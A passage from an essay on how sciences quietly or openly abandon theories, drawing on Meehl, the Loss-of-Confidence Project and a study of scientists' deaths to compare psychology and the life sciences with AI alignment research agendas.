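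Cotra's central estimate was about 2050, and two years later she moved it to about 2040. In a 2026 review of the forecast, the blogger Scott Alexander traced most of the error to the second step. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would halve the computation needed for a given result every two to three years. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the halving time for language models was about eight months. Over five years, halving every two and a half years makes training 4 times as efficient, while halving every eight months makes it about 180 times as efficient.

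2050 is still far off, but reviewers could check what each of these rates implied for 2022 or 2025, then replace the faulty number and keep the rest of the calculation. Nobody could check the biological comparisons in the first step this way, because we won't know how much computation transformative AI requires until someone builds it.

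## How often other sciences give up theories openly

Cotra's forecast consisted of explicit numbers, so a critic could find the faulty one. Most theories are vaguer, and many disappear before anyone establishes whether they are true. Psychologists complained about this decades before anyone worked on AI alignment. Nobody seems to have counted how many theories in any science end with an openly stated verdict, so there is only indirect evidence of how unusual alignment is in this respect.

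### Fading theories in psychology

Paul Meehl's *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978) describes the usual life of a theory in the "soft" areas of psychology, such as the clinical, social and personality branches. Psychologists are enthusiastic at first and apply the theory widely. Then negative results come in, and findings conflict or fail to replicate. Supporters make a separate excuse for each failure, until people lose interest and work on something else. Meehl applied General MacArthur's line about old generals to these theories: "They never die, they just slowly fade away." In astronomy or genetics, he thought, a theory usually either becomes part of established knowledge or is given up when the facts keep contradicting it.

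One of Meehl's examples was "level of aspiration", meaning how much people demand of themselves. When he was a student around 1940, the journals were full of studies of it in schizophrenics, juvenile delinquents and other groups. By the 1970s, textbooks gave it a couple of sentences or left it out. Meehl thought the idea probably had some merit, but psychologists had neither shown it to be empty nor built it into a larger theory.

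Another was the "risky shift", the claim that groups take bigger risks than individuals do. In 1973 Dorwin Cartwright reviewed 196 papers from the previous decade and concluded that they cast serious doubt on the claim they had set out to explain. He came close to rejecting the claim, but added that psychologists still did not know how the risks taken by real groups compare with those taken by individuals.

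Two examples do not establish a rate, and Meehl relied on his colleagues' agreement that the pattern was familiar. He also wrongly expected attachment theory and dissonance theory to fade as the risky shift had. Psychologists still work on both.

### Why weak predictions leave no verdict

Meehl listed 20 features of human psychology that make it hard to study, including the ethical limits on experiments. But he put much of the blame on the theories' predictions. A typical theory in these areas makes only a directional prediction, that one group will score higher than another, whereas a point prediction gives a definite value.

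He explained the difference with an imaginary theory of the weather. The table adds numbers to his example. It assumes that a true theory always predicts correctly, that a worthless one is right only by chance, that any number of rainy days from 0 to 30 is equally likely, and that an observer starts 10 per cent confident in the theory.

| Prediction | Chance that a worthless theory is right | Observer's confidence if it comes true |
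|---|---|---|
| It will rain at some time in April | About 100% | 10% |
| April will be wetter than May | 50% | 18% |
| It will rain on exactly seven days in April | 3% | 78% |
| It will rain on seven named days and no others | Less than 1 in 2 million | Over 99.99% |

Most predictions in soft psychology, like the one about April and May, are easy to satisfy because two groups of people are almost never exactly equal in anything. *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable* (Meehl, 1990) reports Meehl and David Lykken's analysis of a questionnaire answered by 57,000 Minnesota high-school students. They compared 15 variables, such as birth order, religion and the father's occupation, in all 105 possible pairs. Every pair showed a statistically significant relationship, one too strong to put down to chance. A psychologist who picked two of these variables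 at random and guessed the direction of the relationship would therefore be right about half the time, whatever theory the guess was supposed to support.

Meehl (1967) pointed out in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that greater precision makes a test harder for a theory in physics to pass but easier for one in psychology. Suppose a theory predicts that two groups differ by exactly 5 points, and the difference is known only to lie somewhere between −15 and 15. If the measurement is accurate to within 3 points, a worthless theory has a 20 per cent chance of appearing correct. If it is accurate to within half a point, the chance falls to about 3 per cent. But a theory that predicts only that the first group will score higher is more likely to pass as precision improves. A worthless theory of this kind often fails in a small study, which misses many real differences, but it would pass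 half the time in a perfect study, which would detect every difference.

In his 1990 paper Meehl estimated that, in practice, a worthless theory succeeds in about one study in three, far more often than the 5 per cent psychologists usually have in mind. With 37 people in each group and a typical background correlation of 0.30, a study has about a 64 per cent chance of detecting a difference, and half of those differences favour the theory.

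Suppose that ten independent studies test a theory. If the theory is worthless, each study has a 32 per cent chance of supporting it. If it is true but the studies are small, each might have a 60 per cent chance. The worthless theory will then get four or five successes about 34 per cent of the time, and the true one about 31 per cent, so a reader who finds such a score learns almost nothing about whether the theory is true. Meehl was baffled in this way after reading a careful review of a friend's theory, and he argued that bafflement was the correct response to the evidence. It is natural for a baffled reader to then lose interest in the theory.

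Leventhal (1994) replied in *Nudging aside Meehl's paradox* that the fault lies in directional predictions, not in the statistical tests psychologists apply to them. He defended the idea that several directional predictions can together support a theory. A worthless theory would get five independent predictions right only once in 32 attempts, though predictions about the same people are seldom fully independent.

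Some predictions in alignment have been just as weak. Turner expected straight-line distance to the cheese to influence the maze-solving networks. It had the expected effect in nine of 13, but a fair coin tossed 13 times lands heads at least nine times about 13 per cent of the time. Simulator theory included no figure for how often emergent misalignment should occur.

A directional prediction can still put a theory at risk if the test is precise enough to show a clear failure. Google DeepMind's team predicted only that its autoencoder detectors would beat a simple probe on unfamiliar prompts, and the detectors clearly did not. Meehl also suggested intermediate predictions for theories that cannot predict exact values, such as the order in which several groups will score or the shape of a curve. Shard theorists could, for example, have ranked several training schemes by how strongly each would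 make a network pursue cheese.

### How many researchers disown their findings

Researchers are also reluctant to disown single findings, and someone has collected figures on this. In 2016 the psychologist Dana Carney announced that she no longer believed in the effects of "power poses", confident postures that she and her colleagues had studied. Her statement inspired the Loss-of-Confidence Project. *Putting the Self in Self-Correction* (Rohrer, Tierney and colleagues, 2021) describes how the project invited psychologists to write about one of their own published findings that they no longer trusted. They had to have lost confidence because of a problem with the theory or methods for which they took responsibility, so another group's failure to repeat the result did not qualify.

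Julia Rohrer recalled in Social Science Space (2021) that almost everybody agreed such a project was urgently needed, but barely anybody submitted a statement. The organisers had 13 statements after repeated requests.

Seven of these admitted to some form of p-hacking, which means trying several analyses or exclusions and reporting those that give the desired result. Simine Vazire wrote that she had picked the most striking results for a paper with 740 citations. Julia Strand had reported that watching a circle pulse in time with speech makes listening less effortful. When she tried to repeat the experiment, she found that her software had added a delay to the trials without the circle. The title of the corrected paper states that the circle increases effort.

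The organisers also ran an anonymous survey, which 316 scientists completed. Of these, 44 per cent said they had lost confidence in at least one of their findings. Another 14 per cent were unsure whether their case counted, and some of them still believed in an effect but no longer in their explanation of it. Among those who had lost confidence, 52 per cent said the main reason was their own questionable research practices, such as p-hacking.

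Only 17 per cent of the cases were on public record, mostly in later papers, conference talks or social media posts that had no direct link to the original article. The others gave these reasons for keeping quiet, and could choose more than one:

| Reason for not going public | Share |
|---|---|
| Not sure enough about the loss of confidence | 68% |
| The finding had attracted little attention | 46% |
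| It might hurt co-authors' feelings | 33% |
| No suitable place to publish it | 25% |
| Unsure how best to communicate it | 25% |
| Worried about how others would see it | 24% |

The sample is not representative, because Rohrer and colleagues recruited through Twitter, Facebook groups and mailing lists, some of them devoted to research methods, and people who worry about errors were probably more likely to answer. The survey also asked about findings, which are easier to withdraw than theories because a single mistake can invalidate them. If about five in six such cases stay private, researchers probably withdraw whole theories openly even less often, though nobody has measured this.

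The most common reason for silence is that people wait until they are sure, and this applies equally well to theorists. When the evidence is as ambiguous as Meehl described, they may never be sure. Soares, however, announced the failure of MIRI's confidential programme without knowing why it had failed.

### What happens to a field when its leader dies

The physicist Max Planck wrote that a new scientific truth wins because its opponents eventually die, not because they see the light. Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019), in *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, tested a version of this in the life sciences:

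1. From a list of 12,935 eminent scientists, they took the 452 who had died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. The average age at death was 61.
2. They looked up the papers from each scientist's last five years on which he or she was the last author, the place usually reserved for the head of the laboratory. Around each paper they built a small subfield of articles on the same topic, using keywords and the words of titles and abstracts. This gave 3,076 subfields.
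3. They matched these with 31,142 subfields built around papers by eminent scientists who were still alive. The paired papers had appeared in the same journal and year, with similar numbers of authors and citations, and the scientists were of similar age.
4. They compared how output changed in the two groups after the death, leaving out the dead scientist's own papers.

The matching matters because most subfields eventually decline anyway. If a subfield's output falls from 10 papers a year to 9 after a death, while output in the matched subfields falls from 10 to 8, the death appears to have added one paper a year.

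Relative to the matched subfields, output by the dead scientists' former collaborators fell by 20.7 per cent and output by everyone else rose by 8.6 per cent. Collaborators had written only about a tenth of the papers, so total output rose by about 5 per cent, although this figure is too imprecise to rule out no change. Non-collaborators produced 38 per cent more papers that were among the most cited 1 per cent of their year.

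Most of the growth came from scientists who had published little or nothing in the subfield before. They addressed its main questions but drew on newer work and ideas from elsewhere. The eminent scientists had probably not kept them out by controlling grants or journals, since in their last five years only three of the 452 sat on the government panels that judge grant applications and only three edited journals. Newcomers seem to have been reluctant to challenge a famous rival. The increase was about 13 per cent where the dead scientist had been cited more than the median. Where he or she had been cited less, it was about 4 per cent, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

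The newcomers generally did not refute their predecessors, either. Azoulay and colleagues used citations to estimate whether the new papers displaced earlier work, and found that they mostly added approaches alongside it. So even in the life sciences, a subfield can change direction without anyone declaring the old approach false.

It is harder to say whether the change was an improvement. The newcomers did not publish more in total, so their work in the subfield replaced work they would have done elsewhere. An earlier version of the study concluded that star scientists hold on to their positions "a bit too long". The published article was more cautious, because a dominant leader may help a young field build on shared assumptions.

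### Why departures in alignment are different

A scientist's death, especially a sudden one, has nothing to do with whether their theory was about to succeed. About 41 per cent of the deaths were sudden, and output by scientists who had not collaborated with the deceased rose after these deaths too. The subfields that lost a scientist and the matched subfields had also followed similar paths before the deaths. The deaths therefore probably caused the later differences.

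Alignment researchers choose when to leave, and slow progress may be one of their reasons. Suppose ten of 20 agendas are going well and ten have stalled. A successful agenda will produce ten more papers and a stalled one two, whoever leads it. If leaders leave two of the successful agendas and eight of the stalled ones, the agendas that lost their leaders will average 3.6 more papers and the others 8.4, even though the departures had no effect. This problem arises with Taylor's agenda at MIRI, where the work had been going slowly before she left.

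The fields also differ in size. The median subfield in the study already had 58 papers, and thousands of trained biologists could move into it. Shard theory had a few main authors, so when they stopped there was hardly anyone to replace them. Azoulay and colleagues warn that fields where people work alone or in very small groups may behave differently.

Simulator theory looks most like the life-science pattern, because outsiders developed it after janus had moved on. But chatbots had meanwhile become some of the most widely used software in the world, which gave researchers reason enough to study the chatbots' characters, and there is no sign that janus's presence had kept anyone away. Unlike Planck's opponents, people who leave an alignment framework can still answer questions about it or return to it, as the agent foundations researchers did at Resolution.

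### Whether quiet abandonment is a fault

Refuting a theory properly takes time that researchers could spend on a better one. Suppose a decisive test of an abandoned framework takes twelve months and, without a verdict, each newcomer who looks the framework up wastes three months on it. The test saves time only if it would spare more than four people. If only two newcomers would look it up, letting it fade wastes less time.

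A field that insisted on a verdict for every theory would also get some verdicts wrong. If a true theory has a 60 per cent chance of passing each test, a field that rejected theories after one failure would discard 40 per cent of the true ones at the first test. Lakatos asked for leniency towards young research programmes for a similar reason. A theory that fades without being rejected remains available, as agent foundations was to Resolution.

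When researchers abandon a theory without explanation, they mostly hurt people who arrive later and can't tell why the work stopped. Some of what these people need to know exists only in the original researchers' memories. Rohrer and colleagues argue that researchers who run an experiment know which analyses they tried and left out, while an outsider may have to repeat the whole study to discover a problem the researchers already knew about. Theorists likewise know which predictions they quietly dropped and which definitions they could not make work. Taylor's account of her agenda is valuable because it records such things.

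Her account also shows that researchers have an easier option than a full refutation, which is to write a note explaining why the work stopped. The note might take two days to write, and it is worth writing if it saves one newcomer a week of work. Researchers don't need to be certain that the theory is false, since "we stopped because we ran out of ideas for testing this" is useful even if the theory is true. The personal risk may be smaller than people fear, since Rohrer and colleagues report that several psychologists who publicly corrected themselves won their colleagues' approval.

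Such a note has to be where readers will find it. In 2013 Raphael Silberzahn and Eric Uhlmann reported that Germans with noble-sounding surnames, such as Kaiser, were more likely to be managers. Another researcher reanalysed the data and overturned the result, and all three published the correction together in 2014. In January 2018 a national German newspaper still presented the original finding as fact. The journalist corrected her article within a month of learning of the error. Authors on LessWrong can avoid this problem more easily than authors in journals, because they can add the note to the top of the old post.
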